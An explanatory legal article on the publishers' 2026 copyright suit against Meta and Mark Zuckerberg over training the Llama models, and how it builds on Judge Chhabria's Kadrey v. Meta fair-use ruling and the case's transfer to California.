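# How the publishers' 2026 suit against Meta builds on Kadrey v. Meta

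## The two lawsuits and the copyright law behind them

Kadrey v. Meta Platforms and Elsevier Inc. v. Meta Platforms are copyright lawsuits over the books and articles Meta used to train its Llama language models. Thirteen authors filed Kadrey in 2023 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They lost their main claim in June 2025, when Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the training was fair use on the evidence before him, but added that plaintiffs with better evidence of market harm could win such a case. Five publishers, the novelist Scott Turow and Turow's company filed Elsevier in Manhattan on 5 May 2026. The New York court has since transferred the case to California, where Chhabria is expected to hear it.

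Much of the conduct the publishers complain of was already in dispute in Kadrey. *Surprise*, a post by Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work widely read, made this point on the day the new suit was filed. The new suit is therefore interesting for what it adds, which is different plaintiffs, different kinds of work, a second defendant, and far more detail about harm to the market.

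### Exclusive rights and fair use

Copyright gives the owner of an original work several exclusive rights. These cases mainly concern two of them, the right to reproduce the work (make copies) and the right to distribute copies to the public. A person can infringe either right without infringing the other. Downloading a pirated novel infringes the reproduction right, while uploading it for others infringes the distribution right. Copyright protects a book's expression but not its ideas or style, so a claim is harder to make against a model that imitates a thriller writer's style than against one that reproduces the writer's chapters.

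Some unlicensed copying is lawful all the same. Fair use is a defence that permits it after a court has weighed four factors, which Congress wrote into the Copyright Act:

1. The purpose and character of the use: whether the copier was after profit, and whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or different character from the original's.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work: a highly expressive work, such as a novel, weighs against fair use.
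3. The amount of the work that the copier took, judged against what the purpose reasonably required.
4. The effect of the use on the market for, or value of, the copyrighted work.

Judges can give some of these factors more weight than others. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the training claim in Kadrey in its *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). In that ruling, Judge Chhabria followed the Supreme Court in treating the fourth factor as the most important. He reasoned that copyright exists to preserve the incentive to create, and that copying weakens this incentive when it shrinks an author's market.

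The parties in the two cases argue about three forms of harm under the fourth factor. Direct substitution occurs when a model's output reproduces a work or serves as a substitute for that particular work, as when a student reads a chatbot's version of a textbook chapter instead of buying the textbook. Lost licence fees are the payments an owner would have received if the developer had bought permission to train on the work. Market dilution is the loss of sales to large numbers of competing AI-made works that copy none of the owner's text, as when thousands of machine-written romances reduce sales of a human-written one.

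Fair use is an affirmative defence, so the copier has to prove it. In Kadrey, it was the only disputed issue over training. Meta did not dispute that the authors had a prima facie case that it had infringed their reproduction rights, but argued that the copying was fair. A company that loses this argument would not necessarily have to withdraw its models. Judge Chhabria observed that the copier can usually continue if it pays the copyright owner for a licence.

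### Summary judgment and class actions

Judge Chhabria decided the training claim in Kadrey by summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge gives when the evidence leaves no material fact in dispute. If the parties in a fair use case dispute material facts, a jury has to settle them, and the judge then decides whether they amount to fair use. A plaintiff who offers no evidence on a decisive point may lose at summary judgment, before a jury hears the case.

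Both lawsuits began as proposed class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs ask to represent everyone in a defined group. If the judge certifies the class, its members receive notice and may have an opportunity to opt out, as Authors Alliance explained. Defendants usually fight over certification first. In Kadrey, Meta proposed the reverse order, and Judge Chhabria agreed to rule on the authors' own claims before considering a class. This spared Meta the expense of class proceedings, but a victory won before certification binds only the named plaintiffs. Thirteen authors lost their claims, while every other copyright owner, including the publishers, remained free to sue over the same conduct.

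### The copies behind a language model

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next. In Judge Chhabria's account of training, the model removes a word from a passage, predicts the missing word, and adjusts itself according to whether the prediction was right, repeating this billions or trillions of times. Books are especially good training material because they are long, well written and consistent from beginning to end.

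The copying begins when the developer acquires the text. According to the publishers' *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), Meta downloaded works from two kinds of sources. The first was shadow libraries such as LibGen, which are online collections of pirated books and articles. Meta allegedly fetched files from them by torrenting, a method in which users also upload pieces of files to one another. The second was Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of web pages and gives the results away. Two filtered versions of Common Crawl's data made up most of the material for the first Llama model: Meta's CCNet, at 67% (3.3 terabytes), and Google's C4, at 15% (783 gigabytes).

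Preparing the text for training produces more copies. Engineers remove duplicates and junk, save a cleaned file without headers, page images or formatting, and cut the text into chunks. Software then converts the chunks into tokens, the words or word-like units that the model processes. During training, the system repeatedly loads the tokenised text into memory and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned. The publishers count each of these steps as a separate reproduction and allege that Meta repeated them for every new model.

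A court can reach different answers about obtaining and keeping books and about training on them. *Major Publishers Challenge AI Training Practices in Landmark Copyright Suit Against Meta* (Batliner, 2026) describes how Judge William Alsup did so in Bartz v. Anthropic, a case against another AI developer. In June 2025, he held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies was not. Judge Chhabria, ruling two days later, considered the stages together. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, an official summary of the decision, records that he found the first factor in Meta's favour both for training and for downloading works in order to train. A complaint that puts the download and the training in separate counts at least gives a judge an opportunity to consider them separately.

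### The authors' case

The thirteen Kadrey plaintiffs are mostly well-known fiction writers. They include Junot Díaz, Andrew Sean Greer, the playwright David Henry Hwang and the comedian Sarah Silverman, who sued over a memoir. The datasets that Meta downloaded contained all the books whose copyrights the plaintiffs hold, with at least 666 copies in total. None of the plaintiffs had ever licensed a book for AI training or been asked to, though all were open to the idea.

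The Kadrey plaintiffs first sued for direct and vicarious infringement, removal of copyright notices, unfair competition, unjust enrichment and negligence. Judge Chhabria dismissed everything except direct infringement early on. He later allowed them to add two claims that survived Meta's motion to dismiss. These alleged that Meta had distributed their books while torrenting and had removed copyright management information (CMI), which means the copyright notices, author names and similar details attached to a work. Federal law restricts the removal of CMI. A state-law claim about computer access failed.

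On 25 June 2025 Judge Chhabria granted Meta summary judgment on the claim over copying the authors' books for training. The copyright management information (CMI) claim failed two days later because the judge had already held the underlying copying to be fair use, as Barry Sookman's *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (2025) reports. Neither side had sought summary judgment on the distribution claim, so it remained in the case. In June 2026 the authors asked for permission to appeal the fair use ruling, arguing that it involved a novel question on which courts had already divided, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

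### The publishers' case and its six counts

The Elsevier suit covers a much wider range of writing than Kadrey. Elsevier publishes scientific and medical journals, including The Lancet and Cell. Cengage and McGraw Hill are educational publishers, while Hachette and Macmillan sell novels, children's books and general nonfiction. Turow writes legal thrillers, and his company, S.C.R.I.B.E., Inc., owns the copyrights in his published books. In *Publishers and Authors File Class Action Lawsuit Against Meta and Zuckerberg*, the Association of American Publishers, the industry's trade body, called the case the first AI suit by major publishing houses.

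The plaintiffs list 27 sample works, including a paper on liver tumours, James Stewart's calculus textbook and N.K. Jemisin's novel The Fifth Season. They want to represent other owners of registered copyrights in books and journal articles that Meta copied or distributed without permission. Their suit also covers Llama 4 and Muse Spark, a later Meta model, neither of which was at issue in Kadrey.

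The second defendant is Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive. The complaint contains six counts, all of them allegations that no court has yet tested:

1. Reproduction by torrenting: Meta and Zuckerberg copied works by downloading them from LibGen, Anna's Archive, Sci-Hub and other pirate sites.
2. Reproduction from web-scraped datasets: Meta and Zuckerberg copied works by downloading scrapes of the web, such as Common Crawl.
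3. Reproduction during training: Meta and Zuckerberg made further copies while developing and training the Llama models.
4. Distribution by torrenting: Meta and Zuckerberg supplied works to other users of the file-sharing network.
5. Contributory infringement: Zuckerberg knew that the torrenting was infringement and encouraged it by authorising, approving or directing it.
6. Removal of CMI: Meta stripped or altered copyright notices, author names and publication details, in breach of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

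A person is liable for contributory infringement if they knowingly cause or help someone else to infringe. The publishers plead this claim against Zuckerberg alone, as an alternative to the two torrenting counts. If a court finds that he did not copy or distribute anything himself, they can still argue that he is liable for Meta's copying and distribution. The CMI count names only Meta.

The authors in Kadrey also sued over downloading, training, distribution and copyright management information (CMI). They did not sue Zuckerberg, and they had little basis for complaining about web scraping. Judge Chhabria noted that, of the sources for Llama 1 and 2, only Books3, a collection of pirated books, contained any of the works at issue. The publishers allege that Common Crawl is full of their works. They also allege that C4 includes text from a website of the pirate collection Z-Library and from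 Scribd, a subscription service that licenses what it offers. If they can prove this, the scraping count will present the court with copying that Kadrey did not examine.

The plaintiffs seek either statutory damages, which do not require proof of actual loss, or their losses plus the defendants' profits. They also ask for an injunction, an account of what went into the Llama models, and court-supervised destruction of infringing copies.

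Meta has responded publicly that courts have found AI training can be fair use, as they did in Bartz and in Kadrey itself. That response addresses the training count much better than the other counts. Judge Chhabria left open whether Meta had unlawfully distributed books, and in Bartz, Judge Alsup ruled against the developer over pirated copies. Kadrey also didn't approve training in general, because Judge Chhabria confined his ruling to the record that the thirteen authors had made. He thought that unlicensed training on protected works would probably be illegal in most cases.

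PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026) reports that Judge Chhabria related the publishers' suit, Elsevier, to Kadrey on 22 October 2026. Such an order ordinarily brings the later case before the judge who has the earlier one. The publishers have no trial date, according to *Meta Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, a page kept by Keller Rohrback, one of their law firms. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) reports that the first trial in the related Meta cases is set for 3 May 2027, with another plaintiff, Entrepreneur Media.

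| | Kadrey | Elsevier |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs | Thirteen authors | Five publishers, Scott Turow and his company; proposed class |
| Kinds of work | Mostly novels; also plays, stories, memoirs, essays, nonfiction | Journal articles, textbooks, novels, children's books, general nonfiction |
| Defendants | Meta | Meta and Mark Zuckerberg |
| Claims | Reproduction, distribution, CMI removal; others dismissed early | Reproduction (three counts), distribution, contributory infringement, CMI removal |
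| Evidence of market harm | Short snippets of output; lost licence fees; no evidence of dilution | Alleged substitute outputs, lost sales and licence fees, and dilution; all untested |
| Court | Northern District of California | Southern District of New York, then Northern District of California |
| Present status | Training and CMI claims lost in June 2025; permission to appeal sought in June 2026 | Related to Kadrey since 22 October 2026; no trial date |

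## What Judge Chhabria decided in June 2025

The authors in Kadrey asked Judge Chhabria to rule without a trial that Meta's copying was not fair use, and Meta asked him to rule that it was. He issued his 40-page opinion in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 25 June 2025. In the first five pages, he explained why training on copyrighted works without permission will usually be illegal, and why he nevertheless had to rule for Meta.

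Chhabria found that the first, third and fourth fair use factors favoured Meta and that the second favoured the authors. He treated all four as part of one inquiry rather than simply counting them. That inquiry is whether the copying is likely to produce a substitute for the originals and so weaken the incentive to write such works.

### Why training was "highly transformative"

Judge Chhabria reasoned that Meta copied the books to build a tool that can edit an email, translate a passage or write a skit, whereas people read novels and memoirs for entertainment or education. The authors hardly contested this difference, and several testified that they used language models themselves for tasks such as finding recipes, translating documents or getting tax advice.

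A group of law professors supporting the authors made a better argument, that a model training on a book is much like a person reading one, so the purpose is the same after all. Judge Chhabria answered that a model extracts statistical patterns from text, which is not how people read. He added that a professor who copies a book for a student helps one person, whereas Meta built a tool that anyone can use to write, do research or program. This second point also works against Meta, because a tool that helps everyone produce text can also produce competing books in great numbers.

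The authors' own arguments were weaker. They pointed out that Llama does not criticise or comment on their books, as a parody would. Judge Chhabria replied that commentary is only one purpose that can justify copying. They also complained that Llama can imitate their styles on request, but copyright does not protect style.

He left plaintiffs some room on this factor. He wrote that training could be less transformative, though probably still somewhat transformative, if the developer designed the model to produce works that compete with the originals. He saw no sign that Meta had built Llama for that purpose. To make this argument, the publishers would need evidence that Meta intended Llama to produce competing works. Proof that Llama can write a competing textbook would bear on market harm, but would not by itself show that Meta copied textbooks in order to compete with them.

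The first factor also covers whether the use is commercial. The Llama models are free to download, but Meta expected generative AI to earn it between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. Judge Chhabria criticised Meta for trying to dismiss this, but he thought profit mattered less when a use was so transformative, and he still found that the factor favoured Meta. He added that the profit motive could matter a great deal in a case where the copying harmed the market. Meta's use of pirated copies did not change the result either, because he judged the downloading by its ultimate purpose, which was training.

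### Creative books, copied whole

The second factor favoured the authors because novels, plays and memoirs are highly expressive. Meta argued that it favoured Meta instead, because the company had used the books only for their "functional elements". It relied on two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind California's federal judges. In both, a video game company had copied a console maker's code to learn how to make compatible products, and the court thought a fair use defence was likely to succeed.

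Judge Chhabria rejected the comparison. By Meta's own account, Llama learns from word order, word frequency, grammar and syntax, which writers use to express their ideas. He also distinguished the Google Books case, in which authors had sued over a searchable database of scanned books. He reasoned that the database would work just as well if some of the books were gibberish, whereas a language model has to learn from good prose to write it.

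The authors gained very little from this. The second factor rarely decides a fair use dispute, and it matters less once a work has been published, because copying can no longer interfere with the owner's control over first publication. The publishers may do somewhat worse on this factor, because journal articles and textbooks are more factual than novels. But Judge Chhabria noted that copyright still protects the way an author expresses facts, and the factor carries so little weight that it is unlikely to hurt the publishers much.

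Meta won on the third factor, the amount copied, even though it had copied every book in full. Judge Chhabria found this reasonable for the purpose, because both sides agreed that models improve with more high-quality text, and a whole book trains a model better than half of one. He also doubted that the amount mattered much, because copying a whole work poses the greatest risk when the public can then read it, and Llama's users could not read the authors' books through the model. The publishers allege that Llama produces substitutes for their works, which gives them a basis for disputing this second reason.

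In a footnote, he observed that Meta's argument on the third factor could hurt it on the fourth. If training on whole books makes Llama better at writing, it also makes Llama better at writing books that compete with those books.

### Why the fourth factor mattered most

Judge Chhabria rejected Meta's suggestion that a strong win on the first factor should more or less end the inquiry. He gave priority to the incentive to create, so a copier with an admirable new purpose could still lose if the copying would badly damage the market for the originals. But because Meta's transformative use tipped the first factor so strongly against the authors, they had to win "decisively" on the fourth.

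He took the three kinds of market harm separately, and the authors lost on each for a different reason:

- Direct substitution failed on the facts, because neither side's expert could make Llama reproduce more than about 50 words of any of the authors' books.
- Lost licence fees failed in law, because copyright owners are not entitled to a market in licences for a transformative use.
- Market dilution succeeded in principle but failed for want of proof, because the authors offered no meaningful evidence that Llama threatened sales of their books.

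A later plaintiff might revive the direct substitution argument with better tests of Llama's output, and might prove dilution with sales data or expert analysis. But more evidence that publishers sell AI licences would not help the claim for lost licence fees, because Judge Chhabria held that the existence of such a market was irrelevant. To win on that point, the publishers need him or an appeals court to take a different view of the law.

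Under the fourth factor, courts also consider any public benefit from the copying. Meta described many ways language models are useful, but Judge Chhabria gave weight only to benefits connected with the creation of new expression, so help with a tax return, for example, did not count for much. Training on books probably made Llama better at helping people write and develop software, and he found that this tilted the factor slightly further towards Meta.

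### How Meta won on a defence it had to prove

Meta had to prove fair use, yet it won largely because the authors had too little evidence. One might expect a gap in the evidence to hurt the party with the burden of proof. In Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music (1994), the Supreme Court warned that a copier will have difficulty establishing fair use without favourable evidence about the relevant markets.

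But Meta presented evidence from an expert who had examined book sales around the release of Llama 3. He found no discernible effect on the authors' books or on other books in the training data, at least in the period shortly afterwards. Once a defendant has produced such evidence, the plaintiff must respond with evidence a jury could weigh against it. Otherwise, there is no factual dispute for a jury to resolve, and the judge can rule on the defendant's evidence alone.

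The authors mostly replied that sales were irrelevant, because their case rested on reproduced snippets and lost licence fees. They had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. In opposing Meta's motion, they briefly cited an expert report that referred to articles about AI-generated books appearing on Amazon. Judge Chhabria called this speculation, which is not enough to defeat summary judgment.

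The authors also argued that Judge Chhabria could infer harm without data, as a New York appeals court had done in Hachette v. Internet Archive (2024), a case brought by publishers including one of those now suing Meta. The defendant in that case let people download complete copies of books for free, and the court needed only to infer that some readers would take the free copy. Judge Chhabria thought the authors were asking for a much longer chain of inferences. He would have had to assume that Llama could write competing books, that people would use it to write them, that readers would buy them, that those readers would otherwise have bought these thirteen authors' books, and that training on copyrighted material had made Llama meaningfully better at writing such books.

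Meta's evidence was fairly thin, but it was enough because the plaintiffs had presented almost nothing against it. It covered a short period after the release of one model, whereas the fourth factor also concerns future harm and what would happen if every developer copied books in this way. Judge Chhabria acknowledged that Meta had not conclusively ruled out future harm, and that his conclusion might be "in significant tension with reality".

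This is the most useful part of the ruling for the publishers. Judge Chhabria wrote that if the authors had presented any evidence of dilution on which a jury could find for them, he would have had to send the fourth factor to a jury. He even thought a strong enough showing might have won them the fair use issue outright. The threshold for reaching trial is therefore low, but to meet it at summary judgment the publishers will need evidence, not just the allegations in their complaint.

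### What the ruling did not decide

Judge Chhabria described the consequences of his decision as limited. He had certified no class, so it bound only the thirteen authors. He also said he was not declaring Meta's use of copyrighted material lawful, only ruling that these plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments" and failed to build a record in support of the right one.

Two days later, he disposed of the claim about copyright notices in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*. There he wrote, in language that sounds broader, that Meta's copying "must be deemed fair use as a matter of law". But he tied that statement to the evidence these parties presented at summary judgment, so another copyright owner with different evidence could obtain a different result.

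He repeated the point in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026). He wrote that Meta had won because the authors' lawyers had not assembled meaningful evidence of market harm, not because copying works to train AI models "actually is fair use". He also noted that Meta had accepted a risk by having the named authors' claims decided first. If those authors had won, other copyright owners could have decided whether to stay in the class after learning that they had essentially won.

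Meta itself has stressed that the ruling on the downloads depended closely on the facts. When it opposed an early appeal by the authors, Meta (2026) told Judge Chhabria that he had reached his conclusion by applying established law to "specific and undisputed facts". It would be awkward for Meta to tell the same judge that Kadrey had also settled the question for the publishers' works.

### The judge's prediction and how much it counts

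Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California predicted that plaintiffs "will often win" cases like this one, at least when they have better evidence of market effects. He expected market dilution to be the usual reason. He thought owners of some works, such as news articles, might have an even stronger case, while other owners might lose because AI-generated works don't meaningfully compete with theirs. In his view, a nonprofit that trained a model for medical research or national security might win on fair use despite some dilution.

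A judge's remark is dictum (plural dicta) if the judge did not need it to reach the result. Dicta can persuade later courts but do not bind them. The prediction is dictum because Meta would have won without it. *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), from the litigation-tracking site Chat GPT Is Eating the World, classed it as dictum on the day of the ruling. Judge Chhabria came close to saying so himself when he explained that his opening discussion rested largely on his general understanding of generative AI, and that courts cannot decide cases on general understandings.

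His acceptance of market dilution is a harder case. Meta had argued that harm from a model's output should count only if the output itself infringes copyright. Judge Chhabria rejected that argument before he turned to the authors' evidence. The question was properly before him, and he reasoned it through at length. But it's hard to call his answer necessary to the result, because Meta would also have won if he had agreed with it about the law. He could also have assumed that dilution counts, found no evidence of it and stopped there. The argument for calling his answer necessary is that the lack of dilution evidence would hardly have mattered if dilution did not count.

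Judge Chhabria could have left out the passages that most help the publishers, but the parts he needed to reach his decision favour Meta. He had to find that training was transformative, because that finding is why the authors had to win decisively on market harm. He also had to reject their main theory of harm, the claim for lost licence fees.

Lawyers in other cases have been similarly selective. In August 2026, EFF and Chamber of Progress filed a brief supporting an AI developer before Judge Charles Breyer, who sits on the same court as Judge Chhabria. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) cites Kadrey as authority that training is transformative, then urges the court not to let speculative competitive harm tilt the analysis. In the New York litigation against OpenAI, Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that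 the defendants are wrong to rely on Kadrey.

None of these judges has to follow any part of Kadrey. A federal trial judge's decision does not bind other trial judges, even on the same court, or the same judge in a suit by a different plaintiff. Judge Chhabria, for example, disagreed with Judge Alsup's ruling in Bartz. The distinction between holding and dicta therefore matters less for Elsevier than which judge hears the case. Judge Chhabria is expected to hear it, so his remarks are the best available guide to the evidence that would persuade him, though he could change his mind.

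A Ninth Circuit ruling would bind Judge Chhabria, but the authors tried to get one early and failed. They had asked to appeal only the part of his decision about downloading from shadow libraries. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026) reproduces his July 2026 order, in which he called the issue "a difficult one" but refused permission. He preferred to wait for a final judgment in one of the Meta cases, so that the appeals court could consider the main questions about AI training together. A ruling on dilution will also have to wait. In opposing the appeal, Meta called the theory "genuinely novel" and pointed out that the authors had reserved it for a later appeal. The publishers may therefore have to gather their evidence of dilution before they know whether the Ninth Circuit will accept the theory.

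## How the case moved from Manhattan to the judge who decided Kadrey

The publishers sued in Manhattan, in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, although Judge Chhabria in San Francisco was already handling Kadrey and several similar cases against Meta. The suit was assigned to Judge P. Kevin Castel, who sent it to California less than five months later. There the publishers face different precedent and, very probably, Judge Chhabria, who ruled against the authors in Kadrey.

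### What a New York court could have offered

In New York, the publishers would have had a judge who had not yet ruled on Meta's conduct. Judge Castel could have rejected Judge Chhabria's conclusions on transformative use and lost licence fees, but he could also have rejected market dilution, the argument that helps the publishers most, as Judge Alsup did in Bartz.

They would also have had different precedent. Federal trial judges in New York must follow the appeals court for the Second Circuit rather than the Ninth, which covers California. The Second Circuit has decided two major cases about unlicensed digital copies of books, and each side could have cited one of them.

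Authors Guild v. Google (2015) helps Meta more. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books without permission so that people could search the text and see short excerpts called snippets. The court held that this was fair use, even though Google copied whole books for profit, because a search tool serves a different purpose from a book and the snippets were a poor substitute for one. Researchers working for the plaintiffs could piece together no more than 16% of any book. The judges accepted that some people, such as a student checking the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, would find what they wanted in a snippet and not buy the book. But copyright does not protect facts, so a sale lost this way generally did not count against Google. Meta could have tried to extend this reasoning to dilution, since a machine-written thriller can also take sales from Turow without using anything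 his copyright protects.

In Hachette v. Internet Archive (2024), which Judge Chhabria distinguished in Kadrey, the same court ruled for publishers. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, had scanned printed books and lent out the scans. It offered expert evidence that the lending had not hurt sales, while the publishers had no sales data of their own. The judges still found market harm because the Archive had to prove fair use and its evidence did not convince them, whereas Meta's expert evidence was enough in Kadrey.

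A New York judge could also have distinguished Hachette, because the Archive was giving readers the same books for the same purpose. The decision would therefore have helped the publishers most if they could show that Llama reproduces their texts or supplies close substitutes, and much less with dilution. The Second Circuit also decided American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), which is useful to publishers who claim lost licence fees.

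Ninth Circuit precedent is fairly similar to the Second Circuit's. In Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix (2020), a case about a book that combined Dr. Seuss with Star Trek, the Ninth Circuit also held that the copier must produce evidence about the market. In Sega v. Accolade (1992), one of the video game cases that Meta cited in Kadrey, the court found fair use likely even though the copying helped Accolade sell new games in competition with Sega's. Meta can use that decision against the dilution argument much as it could have used Authors Guild in New York. Both appeals courts must also follow the Supreme Court's fair use decisions. The publishers lost some helpful precedent by leaving New York, but losing a judge who would have considered the issues afresh probably mattered more.

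### From Judge Castel to Judge Chhabria

In their *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), Meta and the Kadrey authors told Judge Chhabria in June that Meta was seeking a transfer on two grounds. The first-to-file rule allows a federal court to defer to an earlier suit in another federal court over much the same dispute. Section 1404(a) of the federal judicial code lets a judge move a case to a district where the plaintiffs could have brought it, for the convenience of the parties and witnesses and in the interest of justice.

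Meta had a strong argument on convenience because its headquarters are in the Northern District of California and the Kadrey lawyers had already questioned 25 Meta witnesses under oath. To use the first-to-file rule, Meta also had to stress the similarities between the two suits. The joint statement describes the publishers' claims as overlapping both with the authors' remaining claims and with the training claims that Meta had defeated. The publishers said they would oppose the transfer. They could point to different works, later models and a second defendant, but much of the alleged conduct was the same.

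Meta took some risk by seeking the transfer, because Judge Chhabria had predicted that plaintiffs with better evidence of market harm would often win. But a different judge might have disagreed with him on the points Meta had won in Kadrey.

While the transfer was undecided, Judge Castel refused to let Kenneth Saladin, an emeritus professor of biology, join the case to represent textbook authors, though Saladin may ask again when the court considers class certification. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Proposed-Intervenor Dr. Kenneth Saladin loses bid to intervene in Elsevier v. Meta* (2026) also reports the judge's disclosure that his wife had published a book in 2025, which might have affected her position under the class definition. Textbook authors have their own proposed class action in California, according to Law360's *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training*.

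Judge Castel ordered the transfer on 25 September 2026. Either of Meta's grounds would have justified it, and the same law applies in California whichever he accepted.

Judge Castel's order soon affected Hobbs v. Meta, a proposed class action over Meta's torrenting that authors had also filed in New York, where it was before Judge Engelmayer. PayAuthors' *Joint letter* (2026) reports that, a week after the order, the authors agreed to move their case. They still saw strong reasons to stay in New York but consented "for reasons of efficiency". Their suit went to California on 5 October, according to PayAuthors' *Authors in Hobbs v. Meta, transferred from New York* (2026).

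The transfer sent the publishers' case to Judge Chhabria's court, where another judge could still have heard it. On 14 October, the publishers asked the court to assign it to Chhabria. According to PayAuthors' *Publishers ask that their transferred suit against Meta be assigned* (2026), they argued that both suits concern Meta's torrenting and its training of Llama on pirated collections, and that having one judge hear both would avoid duplicated work and conflicting results. Meta agreed that the cases were related.

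This motion doesn't prove that the publishers had come to prefer Judge Chhabria. The district's local rules require a party to tell the court if it believes its case may be related to an earlier one, and the publishers' reasons closely follow the test in those rules. But if they had wanted a different judge, they would have had to argue that the two suits were too different to be related, and they argued the opposite.

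Judge Chhabria granted the request on 22 October. He related the cases but did not consolidate them into one proceeding, so the publishers keep their own complaint and evidence and can obtain a separate judgment. On 28 October, he also related Hobbs and two suits that individual authors had filed nine days earlier to Kadrey. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026) reports that he cancelled the motion hearings scheduled before other judges in those three cases but left most other deadlines in place.

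### Other cases caught between New York and California

An earlier case against Meta also moved from New York to California. Mike Huckabee, the former governor of Arkansas, and other writers sued in New York over AI training in October 2023. Their case against Meta moved two months later, and Judge Chhabria consolidated it with Kadrey in July 2024. According to Akin's *Further Consolidation of Meta Copyright Cases in California* (2024), Huckabee and several other plaintiffs permanently gave up their claims, while the rest could not add substantive allegations. Lysa TerKeurst, a Christian author who had sued with Huckabee, became one of the thirteen plaintiffs who lost in June 2025.

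The publishers are in a much better position than TerKeurst was. She became a party to Kadrey before Judge Chhabria ruled, so his ruling binds her. The publishers have a separate case and know from his opinion what evidence he thought was missing.

Google is also trying to move a case from New York to the Northern District of California, where authors' suits against it are already pending. The New York case is a proposed class action led by Hachette, in which publishers and authors allege that Google trained its Gemini models on scans obtained for Google Books and on web scrapes containing pirated text. Judge Loretta Preska heard argument on 8 October and reserved her decision, according to PayAuthors' *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026). Google can cite Judge Castel's order as a recent example from the same court, but Judge Preska does not have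 to follow it.

OpenAI also asked the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges who can send similar cases to one court, to bring together twelve copyright suits in the Northern District of California. In its *Transfer Order*, the panel chose New York instead. That kind of transfer covers only the stages before trial, and a case still unresolved after them normally returns to its original court. A section 1404(a) transfer has no such limit, so if the publishers' suit against Meta reaches trial, the trial should take place in California.

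### Which law applies, and whether Kadrey binds the publishers

When a defendant moves a case to another federal court, the new court normally still applies the state law that applied where the plaintiff sued. The Supreme Court established this in Van Dusen v. Barrack (1964). On federal claims, the new judge follows the appeals court for the new circuit, even if the old circuit's appeals court reads the statute differently, because federal law is in theory the same everywhere. The Ninth Circuit adopted this rule in Newton v. Thomason (1994), and the Second Circuit takes the same view.

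All six of the publishers' counts arise under federal law, so Judge Chhabria will have to follow Ninth Circuit precedent. Any appeal will also go to the Ninth Circuit. The publishers can cite Hachette only as persuasive authority.

Kadrey does not bind the publishers. A judgment generally binds only the parties to a case, with a few exceptions, such as for someone who agreed to be bound or who controlled the litigation. In Taylor v. Sturgell (2008), the Supreme Court refused to extend these exceptions to people who merely had similar interests to a losing party. The Kadrey plaintiffs hoped to represent a class that might have included some of the publishers, but the Court held in Smith v. Bayer (2011) that a proposed class action cannot bind absent members if no judge has certified the class.

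Meta does not have the same protection, because it was a party. Under Parklane Hosiery v. Shore (1979), a judge may sometimes hold a defendant to a finding it contested and lost in an earlier case. If Entrepreneur Media, whose case is first in line for trial, proves that Meta knowingly uploaded pirated books, the publishers could ask Judge Chhabria to apply that finding in their own suit, and he would decide whether doing so was fair to Meta. If Meta won on the same point, the publishers could still contest it.

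The authors' lawyers have cited the ruling's limited reach in a dispute over evidence. In the joint statement, they argued that Meta had accepted the risk of further suits when it sought an early decision that would bind only the named authors. They said it therefore could not stop other plaintiffs from questioning its employees just because those employees had testified in Kadrey. Meta replied that the record was already very large, with more than 20 hours of testimony from its official representatives in addition to the 25 individual witnesses. It proposed that the plaintiffs in the related cases share the usual time limits.

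The publishers may soon have the same argument with Meta. Access to the Kadrey record would save them much work, especially on how Meta obtained its training data. But the authors say most of the witnesses testified before the authors knew about the torrenting, so the publishers will probably want some of those witnesses questioned again.

Judge Chhabria is free to decide every issue afresh, but he is unlikely to abandon conclusions he explained at length unless the publishers bring a new argument or different facts. This hurts them most on lost licence fees, which he rejected on the law. His earlier ruling helps them on dilution because he has already accepted that this kind of harm counts. The publishers would have had to persuade Judge Castel of that, but they can now concentrate on proving the harm.

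His view of the downloads from shadow libraries seems less settled, judging by his response when the authors asked for an early appeal.

### The request for an early appeal

The losing side in a federal case usually has to wait for a final judgment before appealing. A trial judge can permit an earlier, or interlocutory, appeal if it concerns a controlling question of law, there is substantial ground for disagreement about the answer, and an immediate ruling may end the litigation sooner. The Ninth Circuit must also agree to hear the appeal. Judge Chhabria told the Kadrey authors that he would consider a request but warned that the appeals court seldom accepts such appeals, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026).

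On 8 June 2026, the authors asked to appeal the ruling that the training purpose made the downloads fair use. They argued that no appeals court had addressed this question and that, in Bartz, Judge Alsup had taken the opposite view from Judge Chhabria. Judge Alsup had written that pirating books that were available to buy was "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copier used them immediately for a transformative purpose and then discarded them.

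Meta replied that the authors had left out his next sentence, where he said he did not need to decide the case on that rule. He had relied instead on evidence that Anthropic kept the pirated books as a general library for many possible uses. Meta said that it had used its downloads only for AI research, development and training, so the two judges had reached different results on different facts.

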